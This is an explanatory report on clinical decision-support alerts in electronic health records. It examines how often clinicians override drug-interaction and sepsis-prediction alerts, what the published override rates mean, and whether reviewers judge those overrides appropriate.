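# Alert fatigue and high override rates in clinical decision support

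## What is a clinical alert, and what does it mean to override one?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians warnings, reminders or recommendations about a particular patient. It usually runs inside the electronic health record, the computer system that holds the patient's diagnoses, test results and medicines. An alert is one such message. It may concern a dangerous pair of drugs, a recorded allergy, an overdue vaccine, or vital signs that suggest the start of a serious infection. Clinicians can usually dismiss an alert, and they usually do. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite a range of 49 to 96 percent in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. The meaning of such a figure depends on what makes an alert appear and what the clinician does with it.

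### One prescription, step by step

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a prescribing system used by 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Suppose a patient at one of these practices already takes fluoxetine, an antidepressant, and comes in with migraine. The doctor enters an order for sumatriptan, a common migraine drug.

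The software checks the new drug against the patient's active medication list, using roughly 5,000 interaction rules. This hospital drew on commercial databases for its rules, and its own committee reviewed and approved them. Most hospitals likewise do not write such rules from scratch. The software finds a match because fluoxetine and sumatriptan together raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a reaction to excess serotonin that can be fatal. A window opens over the order with the name of the interaction, a recommended course of action (often to avoid using both drugs) and a link to a longer reference text.

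The doctor can now cancel the order or override the alert. To override it, the doctor must pick a reason from a short menu: will monitor as recommended, will adjust the dose as recommended, the patient has already tolerated the combination, no reasonable alternatives, or "other", which requires a free-text explanation. The doctor can also order follow-up tests from the same window. After that, the prescription goes through.

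The reason "Will monitor as recommended" records only what the clinician intended. Slight and colleagues had to read the patient's chart to find out whether anyone later ordered the blood test. In 80 of the 496 overrides they sampled, the clinician chose "other" and wrote nothing in the box. Many systems do not ask for a reason at all, so in this report an override means continuing without doing what the alert recommends, whether or not the clinician says why.

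### Interruptive alerts, passive alerts and hard stops

The window in the example is an interruptive alert, which stops the doctor's work until the doctor answers it. A passive alert appears on the screen without stopping the work. Both kinds can give the same advice and differ only in how they deliver it. *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Blecker, Pandya and colleagues, 2019) describes two versions of a tool that suggested a standard heart-failure drug for hospital patients who might benefit from it. One version interrupted clinicians while they were entering orders, and the other appeared as an item in the sidebar of the record.

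A hard stop is an alert that the clinician cannot dismiss, so it blocks the order. The Boston system used hard stops only for life-threatening interactions, and the doctor had to discontinue one of the two drugs to proceed. Interactions likely to cause serious injury produced the window with the menu of reasons, a kind of alert that designers sometimes call a soft stop. Less serious interactions produced a passive alert. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a review of software that questions unnecessary scans, describes similar distinctions outside prescribing, with hard stops that block an imaging order and soft stops that let it through once the physician gives a reason.

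Nearly all published override rates concern alerts that interrupt but can be dismissed. A hard stop has no override rate because it can't be dismissed, and it is hard to tell whether a clinician ignored a passive alert or never saw it. Interruptive alerts are a small share of the alerts the software produces. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 51 million alert events in hospital care at the Mayo Clinic over six months of 2023. Almost 93 percent were passive or never appeared on anyone's screen, but the rest still amounted to millions of interruptions.

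### Fixed rules and predictive models

The sumatriptan alert follows a fixed rule that opens a window when someone orders drug B for a patient who takes drug A. Reminders about routine care work similarly. In the clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, a reminder usually appeared when the clinician opened the patient's record, and factors such as age, sex, diagnosis and the time since the last test or vaccine triggered it.

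Fixed rules are easy to inspect but often crude. Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, point out that most systems trigger interaction alerts on the pair of drugs alone, with little or no regard for the patient. For example, taking a potassium supplement with a diuretic that conserves potassium is hazardous if the patient's blood potassium is already high, but a rule that does not check the blood test fires for everyone on the combination. Rules also depend on the accuracy of the patient's record. One clinician interviewed by Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, described patients whose itching on opioids, a common side effect, had long ago been recorded as an allergy, so every new opioid order now triggers an allergy warning.

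Unlike a rule written by hand, a predictive model derives relationships from training data and then produces an output such as a prediction, a classification or a recommendation. *Decision support interventions*, guidance from ONC, the US government's health IT office, treats this as the defining feature of such models. The best-known example in hospitals concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic, a large vendor of health records, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the second version as of August 2025.

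That version uses 66 features of the patient's record and produces a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, note that a higher score means higher risk but is not a probability, so a score of 40 does not mean a 40 percent chance of sepsis. An alert fires when the score reaches a threshold that each health system chooses for itself.

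### Sensitivity, positive predictive value and the threshold

Two measures of an alert's performance are sensitivity, the share of real problems that trigger an alert, and positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. An alert can do well on one and badly on the other.

Tuttle and colleagues ran the Epic model silently in a three-hospital system near Boston, so it produced scores that no clinician saw. They used a threshold of 25, which the vendor suggested for a first evaluation. The table sorts the 31,951 hospital stays by whether the score reached 25 and whether the patient developed sepsis. The approximate figures are calculated from the published error rates.

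| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 25 (alert) | 650 | about 3,830 | about 4,480 |
| Score stayed below 25 (no alert) | 399 | about 27,070 | about 27,470 |
| All stays | 1,049 | 30,902 | 31,951 |

The model flagged 650 of the 1,049 patients who developed sepsis (the sepsis column), so its sensitivity was 62 percent. Of the roughly 4,480 patients it flagged (the alert row), those 650 make up 14.5 percent, which is its PPV. About six out of seven flagged patients never developed sepsis.

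Much of the second figure reflects how rare sepsis was rather than a flaw in the model, and any alert for a rare event has the same problem. Only about 12 percent of patients without sepsis triggered an alert, compared with 62 percent of patients with sepsis. But there were about thirty times as many patients without sepsis, so false alerts still far outnumbered correct ones.

With a lower threshold, every patient who scored above 25 still sets off the alert, and so do some with slightly lower scores. Sensitivity and the number of false alarms can therefore only rise or stay the same. The newly flagged patients come from the "no alert" row of the table, where stays without sepsis outnumber stays with it by almost 70 to 1. As a hypothetical example, suppose a lower threshold caught 100 of the 399 missed cases and also flagged one in twenty of the 27,070 stays without sepsis that had not set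 off an alert before. Sensitivity would rise from 62 to about 71 percent, but false alarms would increase by about 1,350 and PPV would fall from 14.5 to 12.6 percent. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more patients.

Each hospital has to choose its own alert threshold. When Wong and colleagues tested the model at four US health systems, the threshold needed to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37, with a PPV between 13 and 26 percent. The choice also depends on whether people fear missed cases or false alarms more. Staff who approve alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston told Khan and Schnipper that the hospital leans heavily toward alerting too much, because a missed case can mean a safety incident or a citation from its accreditor. Clinicians who receive the alerts said they could tolerate false positives when the danger was serious but wanted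 fewer when it was not.

The table counts each hospital stay once, but the score updates all day and can trigger repeated alerts for the same patient. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked every hour whether a high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours, PPV averaged about 4 percent, or 24 false alerts for each true one. That is probably closer to what a clinician on the ward would experience, although hospitals often mute repeat alerts, which changes the ratio.

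### Override, acceptance and alert fatigue

The override rate is the number of overridden alerts divided by the number shown, and the acceptance rate is the remainder. In three years of data from Slight and colleagues, doctors overrode 14,966 of 24,849 interaction alerts, an override rate of 60 percent and an acceptance rate of 40 percent.

Studies differ in what they count as accepting or overriding an alert, so two hospitals whose clinicians behave identically could report different override rates. Ancker and colleagues counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the set of orders it highlighted, even if the clinician only looked at the orders and closed them again. Al Wahsh and colleagues counted an alert as overridden when the user neither accepted nor acknowledged it, so clicking "acknowledge" was enough to avoid an override even if the patient's care didn't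 change.

None of these counts shows whether the clinician was right to override the alert. An override is considered appropriate if reviewers check the patient's record against a set of criteria and judge the override clinically correct.

Overriding an alert is different from alert fatigue, which AHRQ's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes as busy clinicians becoming desensitized to safety alerts and so ignoring them or failing to respond properly. The usual causes are too many alerts and too many irrelevant ones. Ancker and colleagues distinguish two ways this might happen. In cognitive overload, clinicians have more alerts and information than they can attend to. In desensitization, they respond less to an alert after seeing it repeatedly. Researchers disagree about how to measure either. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical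 decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews offered any working measure of alert fatigue.

Alert fatigue is a proposed explanation for overriding, although people often use the two terms as if they meant the same thing. Imagine a doctor who receives 100 warnings, of which 10 are correct. If she reads every one, dismisses the 90 false ones and acts on the rest, her override rate is 90 percent and she shows no fatigue. A colleague who has stopped reading and dismisses everything has a rate of 100 percent, which is only slightly higher, but misses all 10 correct warnings. A third doctor might read each warning carefully and still wrongly override three of the correct ones because of poor judgment rather than fatigue.

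### Malfunction and drift

An alert malfunction occurs when an alert fires wrongly, or fails to fire, because of a faulty rule, code or data feed. This differs from an alert that works as intended but isn't much use. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016) reports a case from Brigham and Women's Hospital involving amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can harm the thyroid. An alert reminded clinicians to check thyroid function in patients taking the drug. The reminders stopped after someone changed the drug's internal identifier in a different computer system, because the rule no longer matched the drug.

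Drift is a fall in a model's accuracy after deployment because patients, practice or data have changed, and it can happen even when the code still works. Suppose a sepsis model counts the ordering of a certain blood test as a warning sign, because doctors used to order it only for patients they were worried about. If the hospital starts giving that test to everyone on admission, the model will overestimate the risk of sepsis in healthy patients, and its scores will become less reliable.

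A change in clinical practice can make an alert fire more often even when nobody has changed the alert, as a case at the Mayo Clinic shows. In April 2023, there was a sharp rise in how often the clinic's staff were alerted that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Al Wahsh and colleagues report that technical staff found no logical errors and no changes to the alert, but the clinic had ended universal masking for COVID-19 around that time. They class the surge as a malfunction. It was not drift in the strict sense, because the alert followed a fixed rule and involved no model. Drift may be harder to notice than this surge was, because a model can lose accuracy and still fire about as often as before.

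Clinicians who dismiss alert after alert may start ignoring the correct ones too. The AHRQ primer describes a hospitalized teenager who received 38 times the proper dose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the ordering physician to "just ignore the alerts." Clinicians may also fail to notice when a model is failing. If six of every seven sepsis alerts are already false, staff on the ward might not notice a rise to nine in ten. The people who maintain the alerts may miss it too. An information systems employee told Khan and Schnipper that the team had "probably slacked a bit" in reviewing alerts after launch.

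## How often do clinicians override alerts?

The range of 49 to 96 percent that Ancker and colleagues cite comes from a 2006 review of drug safety alerts by van der Sijs and colleagues. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies published since 2000 and found nearly the same range, 46.2 to 96.2 percent. The low figure comes from a single study at a teaching hospital in Massachusetts and combines six kinds of alert, including suggestions to switch to a drug on the hospital's approved list. The high figure comes from a single study at a hospital in Tel Aviv and covers warnings about doses, duplicate drugs and interactions. Such a range shows that overriding is common nearly everywhere, but it doesn't show what rate is typical.

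### Two averages for the same kind of alert

Several reviewers have estimated the typical override rate for drug-interaction alerts, the most studied kind. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pools 16 studies and puts the rate among physicians at 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 85 to 95. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found a rate of 79.8 percent, with an interval of 73.0 to 86.7. Their review covers 44 studies, but only 25 of those reported how often clinicians accepted or overrode alerts. In March 2026 the review was an unreviewed preprint submitted to JMIR Human Factors, and no final version appears to have come out since.

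Ten points is a large gap between two averages that supposedly measure the same thing. It arises partly because the studies disagree so much with each other. In the 16-study analysis, I², which is roughly the share of the variation between studies that reflects real differences rather than chance, was 100 percent. The confidence intervals are therefore easy to misread, because they describe uncertainty about the average, not the spread between hospitals. Override rates in the individual studies pooled by O'Sullivan and colleagues ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent, far outside the confidence interval for their average.

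Because override rates differ so much between studies, the average depends heavily on which studies are included and how they are weighted. *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, 2022) lists 34 studies and gives alert and override counts for 29 of them. Together, those 29 recorded about 3.65 million overrides out of 4.04 million alerts, or 90 percent. Averaging the 29 rates with equal weight gives 81 percent. More than three quarters of the alerts come from one study of ten US sites, where the rate was 91 percent, so the 90 percent figure mostly reflects that study.

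The gap between the two published estimates probably comes more from the choice of studies than from how they were weighted. Weighting would fit the numbers well, but the standard method for pooling studies that disagree this strongly gives them nearly equal weight.

The underlying counts are also less reliable than the decimal places in the rates imply. Villa Zapata and colleagues list two Massachusetts studies, each with exactly 24,849 outpatient alerts over 36 months. These are almost certainly the same alerts, but the listed override rates are 60 and 55 percent. The 60 percent rate is from the study by Slight and colleagues, for which Poly and colleagues give 60 percent in one table and 53.4 percent in another. The 53.4 percent is actually the share of the sampled overrides that came from the ten most common combinations of drug classes.

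### Three hospital systems

In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023) counted 7,098 interaction alerts at a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, during 2020. That was about one alert for every 13 drug orders. Physicians overrode 6,551 of the alerts, or 92 percent.

Override rates can be high even for serious alerts. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022) looked only at alerts that the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium classed as "very severe". Doctors overrode 88.2 percent of the 38,409 alerts, although they had to type a reason and confirm it with a password each time.

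But the label "very severe" described the drug pair, not necessarily the patient's situation. The software looked for interacting drugs within seven days before and after each new prescription, so if a doctor stopped one blood thinner and started another, the alert fired even though the patient never took both. Alerts about two blood thinners made up half of the total, and doctors overrode 92.2 percent of them, usually explaining that the treatments did not overlap. Override rates for other pairs varied widely. Doctors overrode 94.5 percent of alerts about certain cholesterol drugs combined with certain antifungals, but only 43.4 percent of those about two particular sedating or antipsychotic drugs combined with a common class of antibiotics.

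The 60 percent override rate in Slight and colleagues' Boston-area practices is near the bottom of the range. Their hospital system had spent years removing unimportant warnings, which may well explain the low rate. Screening doesn't guarantee a low rate, however, since a panel of doctors and pharmacists had also reviewed Leuven's categories. Villa Zapata and colleagues also list a later Massachusetts study, by Edrees and colleagues, in which clinicians overrode 96 percent of high-priority interaction alerts in a newly installed commercial system.

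### Alert type, setting and profession

Alerts cover more than drug interactions. The table gives the override rates that Poly and colleagues report, by alert type, for three places. A dash means they give no figure.

| Type of alert | Outpatient practices, 2009–2011 | Intensive care in Massachusetts, 2016–2017 | Hospital in Tel Aviv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 91.9% | 95.6% |
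| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 83.6% | – |
| Dose | – | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | – | 96.0% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 97.1% | 92.3% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 2.3% | – |
| Not on approved drug list | 85.0% | – | – |

No type of alert has a typical override rate. Clinicians in the outpatient practices accepted most warnings about duplicate drugs, while those in Tel Aviv overrode nearly all of them. The software and the rules behind it seem to matter at least as much as the subject of the warning. Some of the variation may come from what researchers counted rather than how clinicians behaved. The rate for age-related alerts in intensive care was 2.3 percent in one study and 87.1 percent in an earlier one, and the researchers were probably not counting the same thing.

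Comparisons within one institution are more informative because the software is the same. In a Korean study by Ahn and colleagues, as reported by Poly and colleagues, clinicians overrode 94 percent of interaction alerts in the emergency department and 57 percent on general wards. Emergency doctors often give a single dose under time pressure. An interaction may matter less with a single dose, or the doctors may have less time to think about it. The override rates alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

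Nearly all of these figures describe doctors, so there is little evidence on how professions differ. One exception in Villa Zapata and colleagues' list is a study of 15 Swiss community pharmacies, where staff overrode 289 of 510 interaction alerts, or 57 percent. That rate is low, but a pharmacist checking someone else's prescription faces a different decision from the doctor who wrote it, and 510 alerts is a small sample. Among doctors, seniority may not matter much. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of two university hospitals that found no significant difference in override rates by level of training.

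### Have override rates gone up?

Override rates for allergy alerts have probably risen over time. Légat and colleagues cite a study of two large academic medical centers where the override rate rose from 83.3 percent in 2004 to 87.6 percent in 2013. Another study they cite found a steeper rise, from 68.6 percent in 2001 to 81.2 percent in 2006, although the 2001 figure is based on only 105 alerts.

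No comparable long series from one place exists for interaction alerts. In Villa Zapata and colleagues' list, the nine studies published up to 2009 with usable counts have an average override rate of 78 percent, and the eight published from 2017 onward average 87 percent. The two groups of studies cover different hospitals with different software, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend.

Override rates may rise because clinicians have become less responsive or because the alerts have become less useful. Old and doubtful allergy entries, for instance, can pile up in patients' records and set off more false warnings each year. Even a clinician who judged every alert perfectly would then override more of them.

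### Where "more than 90 percent" is true

Clinicians override more than 90 percent of drug-interaction alerts in many hospitals and clinics, but not in most of the ones studied. Of the 29 studies with counts in Villa Zapata and colleagues' list, 11 found a rate of about 91 percent or higher, and one found a rate just above 90 percent. Rates also exceed 90 percent for alerts about doses and kidney function in some hospitals, including the two in the table, but not for the screened interaction alerts in Boston primary care or the duplicate-drug alerts in the outpatient practices. The claim that clinicians override more than 90 percent of clinical alerts in general is wrong, or at least unproven.

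### What the count leaves out

Even when the figure is accurate, it is a count of log entries, which can far outnumber the decisions behind them. Suppose a doctor enters a set of admission orders and the software lists eight warnings in one window. A single click on "continue" may be logged as eight overrides, even though the doctor made one decision about the whole list, or perhaps didn't read it.

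Repeat alerts inflate the count in a similar way. A patient who has taken two interacting drugs safely for years can set off the same warning, and add another override, at every renewal. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* (2009), Isaac and colleagues found that clinicians were far less likely to accept an interaction alert if the patient had received the drug before, with an odds ratio of 0.03. If clinicians accepted 20 percent of alerts about drugs new to the patient, for example, that ratio would mean they accepted fewer than 1 percent of alerts about drugs the patient had already had. A clinic with many long-term patients could therefore have a much higher override rate than a clinic with many new ones, even if the doctors in both judged interactions the same way.

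The override rate also depends on which alerts are included. Ray and colleagues' review of reviews allowed overrides to include failures to act on alerts that nobody has to dismiss. This definition is defensible, but it can change the rate greatly. If a hospital shows 1,000 interruptive alerts and doctors override 600, the rate is 60 percent. If the hospital also displays 4,000 passive notices and doctors act on 100 of them, the combined rate is 90 percent. Such a large share of passive notices is plausible, since passive and invisible alerts made up almost 93 percent of alert events at the Mayo Clinic. Researchers can also exclude alerts. Leuven's 88.2 percent leaves out its second tier of interaction alerts, labeled "severe", which also interrupted the doctor but did not require an override.

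Some alerts are logged as overridden even though the doctor did what the alert was meant to achieve. Some Leuven doctors, for example, typed in as their reason that they had stopped one of the two drugs when they received the alert, which removed the risk from the combination.

The override rate is also a poor measure of how much a system bothers people. If Leuven had switched off every alert about two blood thinners, its doctors would have seen half as many "very severe" warnings, but the override rate would have dropped only from 88 to about 84 percent, because doctors overrode most of the remaining alerts too. Alerts can also sometimes change treatment even when the override rate is high. Van De Sijpe and colleagues analyzed survey answers from 173 Leuven doctors, and 84 said an interaction alert had led them to change a prescription in the previous three months. Only about one in ten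 of the doctors invited had replied, and those who did may have been the ones who liked the system.

### What happened after the override: the Geneva study

An override records what the doctor did in the few seconds the alert was open. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* (Simona, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) covers the week after an alert, using data from an acute geriatric ward and an orthopedic ward at Geneva University Hospitals from July 2020 to April 2021.

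The alerts concerned the QT interval, a stretch of the heartbeat that doctors measure on an electrocardiogram (ECG). Many common drugs lengthen it, including some antidepressants, antipsychotics and anti-nausea medicines. If the interval becomes too long, the patient can develop torsades de pointes, a rare heart rhythm that can be fatal. The usual precaution is to take an ECG and change the drugs if the interval is too long.

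The Geneva software gives each drug a score from 0 (no effect on the QT interval) to 3 (strong effect) and adds up the scores of everything the patient has been prescribed. For example, a patient prescribed amiodarone (3) and the antipsychotic haloperidol (2) has a total of 5. If the total is 4 or more, a window interrupts the doctor, who can choose "continue" or "cancel" without being asked for a reason.

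Simona and colleagues selected 154 patients whose doctors had overridden such an alert, 123 of them in geriatrics and 31 in orthopedics. The usual method would count all of these alerts as having had no response. The researchers then checked the charts to see whether, after each patient's first high-risk alert, anyone had taken an ECG or changed the drugs enough to bring the score below 4.

| Time since the alert | Geriatrics (123 patients) | Orthopedics (31 patients) |
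|---|---|---|
| Within 1 day | 60.2% | 45.2% |
| Within 3 days | 78.9% | 58.1% |
| Within 5 days | 86.1% | 71.0% |
| Within 7 days | 91.9% | 80.6% |

These percentages are effectively the share of patients who had an ECG. Only 3 of the 154 patients, all in geriatrics, had a drug changed. Each had an ECG first, which showed a QT interval of more than 500 milliseconds, a level at which the risk of torsades rises sharply. The doctors replaced an antibiotic, lowered the dose of an antidepressant and paused an antipsychotic.

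The doctors arguably responded sensibly, since they kept the drugs, checked patients' hearts, and made a change when the test showed a problem. But Simona and colleagues point out that many of the alerts involved drugs with safer alternatives, and they see missed chances to reduce the risk in advance.

A larger problem is that the study had no control group of similar patients without alerts, so it is unclear whether the alerts led to the ECGs. The geriatric patients were 86 years old on average and more than a third had cardiovascular disease, so many would have had an ECG that week anyway. Only 5 ECG requests listed QT risk as the reason, and 66 listed no reason. Simona and colleagues attribute the ECGs in the three patients whose drugs changed to concern raised by the alert, but for most of the others the alert's role is unknown. They also mention an earlier study in which only about 25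 percent of patients outside intensive care had an ECG within a week of an interaction alert, but that study took place in a different hospital at a different time, so it can't replace a control group.

The study included only patients whose QT alerts had been overridden, so it left out cases in which a doctor saw the warning and clicked "cancel". The 2 percent is therefore the share of overrides that were followed by a drug change. The share of all QT alerts that led to a change could be higher.

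Many alerts also involved drugs the patient was not taking. The software counted medicines prescribed "as needed", such as anti-nausea drugs, even if no one had given them. Without the as-needed drugs, 72 of the 154 alerts would not have fired. The researchers found no cases of torsades, cardiac arrest or fainting from an abnormal heart rhythm during the patients' hospital stays, but they would not have expected any among 154 patients because the complication is so rare.

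Follow-up after an override is sometimes less common. In Slight and colleagues' study, doctors chose "will monitor as recommended" for 121 of the overrides that passed the reviewers' first screening. The charts showed that the monitoring took place in 43 of those cases.

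## Are most overrides correct?

Clinicians can correctly override more than nine in ten alerts because dangerous orders are rare. Suppose doctors enter 1,000 drug orders, of which 10 are hazardous. The software flags 9 of the hazardous orders and 99 (10%) of the 990 safe ones. Of the 108 alerts, 99 (92%) are for safe orders, so doctors would be right to override them.

| | Hazardous orders | Safe orders | All orders |
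|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No alert | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| All orders | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 alerts are correct, a PPV of 8.3 percent. A doctor who made no mistakes would change those 9 orders and override the other 99 alerts, for an override rate of 91.7 percent. That is almost exactly the rate Alanazi and colleagues found in Medina.

If the software flagged half as many safe orders and still caught 9 hazardous ones, the perfect doctor's override rate would fall only to about 85 percent. The rate also depends on how common hazards are. If 50 of the 1,000 orders were hazardous and the software had its original accuracy, it would catch 45 of them and wrongly flag 95 safe orders, and the perfect doctor would override 68 percent of alerts.

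If a doctor dismissed all 108 alerts unread, reviewers would still find 99 of the overrides (91.7 percent) clinically appropriate, because 99 of the alerts were false. A study that finds 90 percent of overrides appropriate therefore reveals little about doctors' judgment unless it also reports how many of the alerts were false.

### What reviewers found

Researchers usually draw a sample of overrides and have pharmacists or physicians check each patient's record against criteria fixed in advance. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent. The lowest share was for kidney function alerts and the highest was for drug allergy alerts, both in outpatients.

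The table gives the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate in three of those studies. Both intensive care studies took place at Brigham and Women's Hospital, one before and one after the hospital replaced its own software with a commercial system in 2015.

| Type of alert | Outpatient practices, 2009–2011 | Intensive care, 2009–2011 | Intensive care, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 92% | 94% | 83.4% |
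| Duplicate drug | 82% | – | – |
| Drug interaction | 12% | 84% | 82% |
| Dose | – | – | 43.9% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 27% | 87.5% |
| Patient's age | 39% | 57% | 14.3% |
| Not on approved drug list | 57% | – | – |

Reviewers in the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues judged about 53 percent of overrides appropriate. In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2018), Nanji, Seger and Slight put the share at about 60 percent for hospital patients. Most overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug warnings were appropriate, while most overrides of warnings about kidney function and age were inappropriate.

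Allergy overrides tend to be right because the recorded allergies are often imprecise. In the later intensive care study, acetaminophen, a common painkiller, accounted for the most allergy overrides. Most of the patients involved had a recorded allergy to a pill that combines acetaminophen with another drug, such as the opioid oxycodone, so the software treated them as allergic to both ingredients.

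The share of kidney alert overrides in intensive care that were correct rose from 27 to 87.5 percent, probably because the alerts had become worse rather than because doctors' judgment had improved. Unlike the old software, the new software fired on orders for potassium, magnesium and other electrolytes. Reviewers considered these alerts clinically insignificant, and they made up half of the kidney alerts in the later sample.

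Clinicians in the later study overrode very few age alerts, by contrast, and reviewers judged only 3 of the 21 overrides appropriate. The alerts were apparently specific enough that clinicians usually followed them and rarely had a good reason to override them.

Results also depend on the drugs in the sample. The 43.9 percent figure for dose alerts comes from 41 overrides, mostly for sedatives such as lorazepam. *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides* also covers dose alerts in intensive care, but its most common drug was insulin, and reviewers judged almost 90 percent of the overrides appropriate.

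Slight and colleagues reviewed 496 overrides of interaction alerts in Boston primary care and judged 338 of them (68.2 percent) appropriate. They sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, out of 1,718 in total, so the percentage may well be different for the other prescribers.

The most favorable large result comes from Leuven, where hospital pharmacists check overrides of "very severe" interaction alerts. Van De Sijpe and colleagues report that the pharmacists reviewed 14,320 overrides and recommended a change in 453 (3.2 percent). Doctors accepted 79 percent of the recommendations, which suggests they usually agreed that a change was needed.

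More than half of the reviewed overrides concerned two blood thinners, and both drugs were still active in only 1.1 percent of those cases. Excluding those cases, 5.9 percent of overrides led to a recommendation. The share reached 12.6 percent for certain cholesterol drugs combined with certain antibiotics, and 15.9 percent for the epilepsy drug valproic acid combined with carbapenems, a group of antibiotics.

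An override that drew no recommendation was not necessarily correct. The whole checking service had half of one full-time post, and these overrides, about 23 per working day, were only part of its work. The pharmacists may have let doubtful cases pass because of this workload and because they were dismissing about 97 percent of what they saw.

### Harm after right and wrong overrides

If reviewers' judgments are sound, patients should do worse after overrides judged inappropriate. The later intensive care study tested this with 2,448 overrides from six units. About a third of the overridden orders never resulted in a dose. For the rest, the researchers searched patients' charts for the kind of injury the alert had warned about. They found 16.5 possible or definite injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones, a sixfold difference.

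One patient arrived with a QT interval of 535 milliseconds, already dangerously long. The patient was taking the HIV drug ritonavir and receiving an antipsychotic when a doctor overrode an alert and prescribed trazodone, an antidepressant. The patient's heart stopped, and the patient died a few days later. Reviewers classed the override as a possible cause.

The sixfold difference probably overstates the danger of a wrong override. Of the 56 injuries, 52 were only possible ones, and 36 were prolonged QT intervals, which the study counted as harm even if the patient had no symptoms. Reviewers also used the patient's QT interval before treatment to judge whether an override was appropriate, so they could mark one as wrong because the interval was already long. That patient was then more likely to cross the threshold for harm whatever the doctor did. The people who assessed harm did not know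 how the override had been judged, but this doesn't correct for the patient's higher starting risk.

Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, found a smaller difference. Among cases in which the patient received the drugs, reviewers found injuries after 9.4 percent of inappropriate overrides and 4.3 percent of appropriate ones. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, found no injuries after 43 overrides in which patients received drug pairs labeled "contraindicated", meaning that doctors should not combine them.

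Even a correct alert seldom prevents an injury. *What is alert fatigue in healthcare?* (Pharmaceutical Press, 2026) cites a US estimate that alerts on 279,476 prescriptions had probably prevented 402 adverse drug events, or about one for every 700 prescriptions. A later section discusses whether alerts make patients safer overall.

### How reliable are the judgments?

The criteria for judging overrides can determine whether one counts as correct before anyone opens the patient's chart. Slight and colleagues classed whole groups of drug combinations as inappropriate, including those that raise the risk of serotonin syndrome. One of these was fluoxetine with sumatriptan, the pair in this report's opening example. By that rule, the doctor was wrong to override the alert, however well the patient had tolerated the two drugs.

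Such rules may also distort comparisons between doctors. Reviewers judged 44 percent of male doctors' overrides inappropriate, compared with 24 percent of female doctors'. Under the rules, they counted every override for sildenafil (Viagra) with the prostate drug tamsulosin as inappropriate. Mainly male patients take this pair, so male doctors may have had a higher rate because they saw more male patients, though they may also have been less careful.

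Among the 338 overrides that passed the first screening, the charts showed that doctors had carried out the intended action, such as a blood test or a lower dose, in only 214. Counting only those 214 as appropriate would lower the share of appropriate overrides from 68 to 43 percent.

Another estimate, almost certainly for the same alerts, is even lower. The outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues covered the same hospital group and the same three years, and reports the same override rate for interaction alerts, 60.2 percent. Poly and colleagues list only 12 percent of that study's interaction overrides as appropriate. Their tables contain errors elsewhere, so this figure may also be wrong. If it is correct, the choice of sample and criteria changed the result by 56 percentage points.

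Published agreement between reviewers is usually high. Researchers measure it with kappa, which is 0 when two reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Poly and colleagues report values from 0.79 to 0.97. But high agreement is only limited evidence that the reviewers are right, because two people who apply the same written rule will tend to agree even if the rule is bad. The rules also differ between studies. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* notes that there are no uniform criteria for judging how severe an interaction is, or even whether it is real.

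Some of the kappas also measure agreement on something other than whether overrides were appropriate. The 0.84 that Poly and colleagues list for Slight and colleagues' study comes from 80 charts in which a second reviewer checked whether doctors had followed through, not from the judgment that 68.2 percent of overrides were appropriate.

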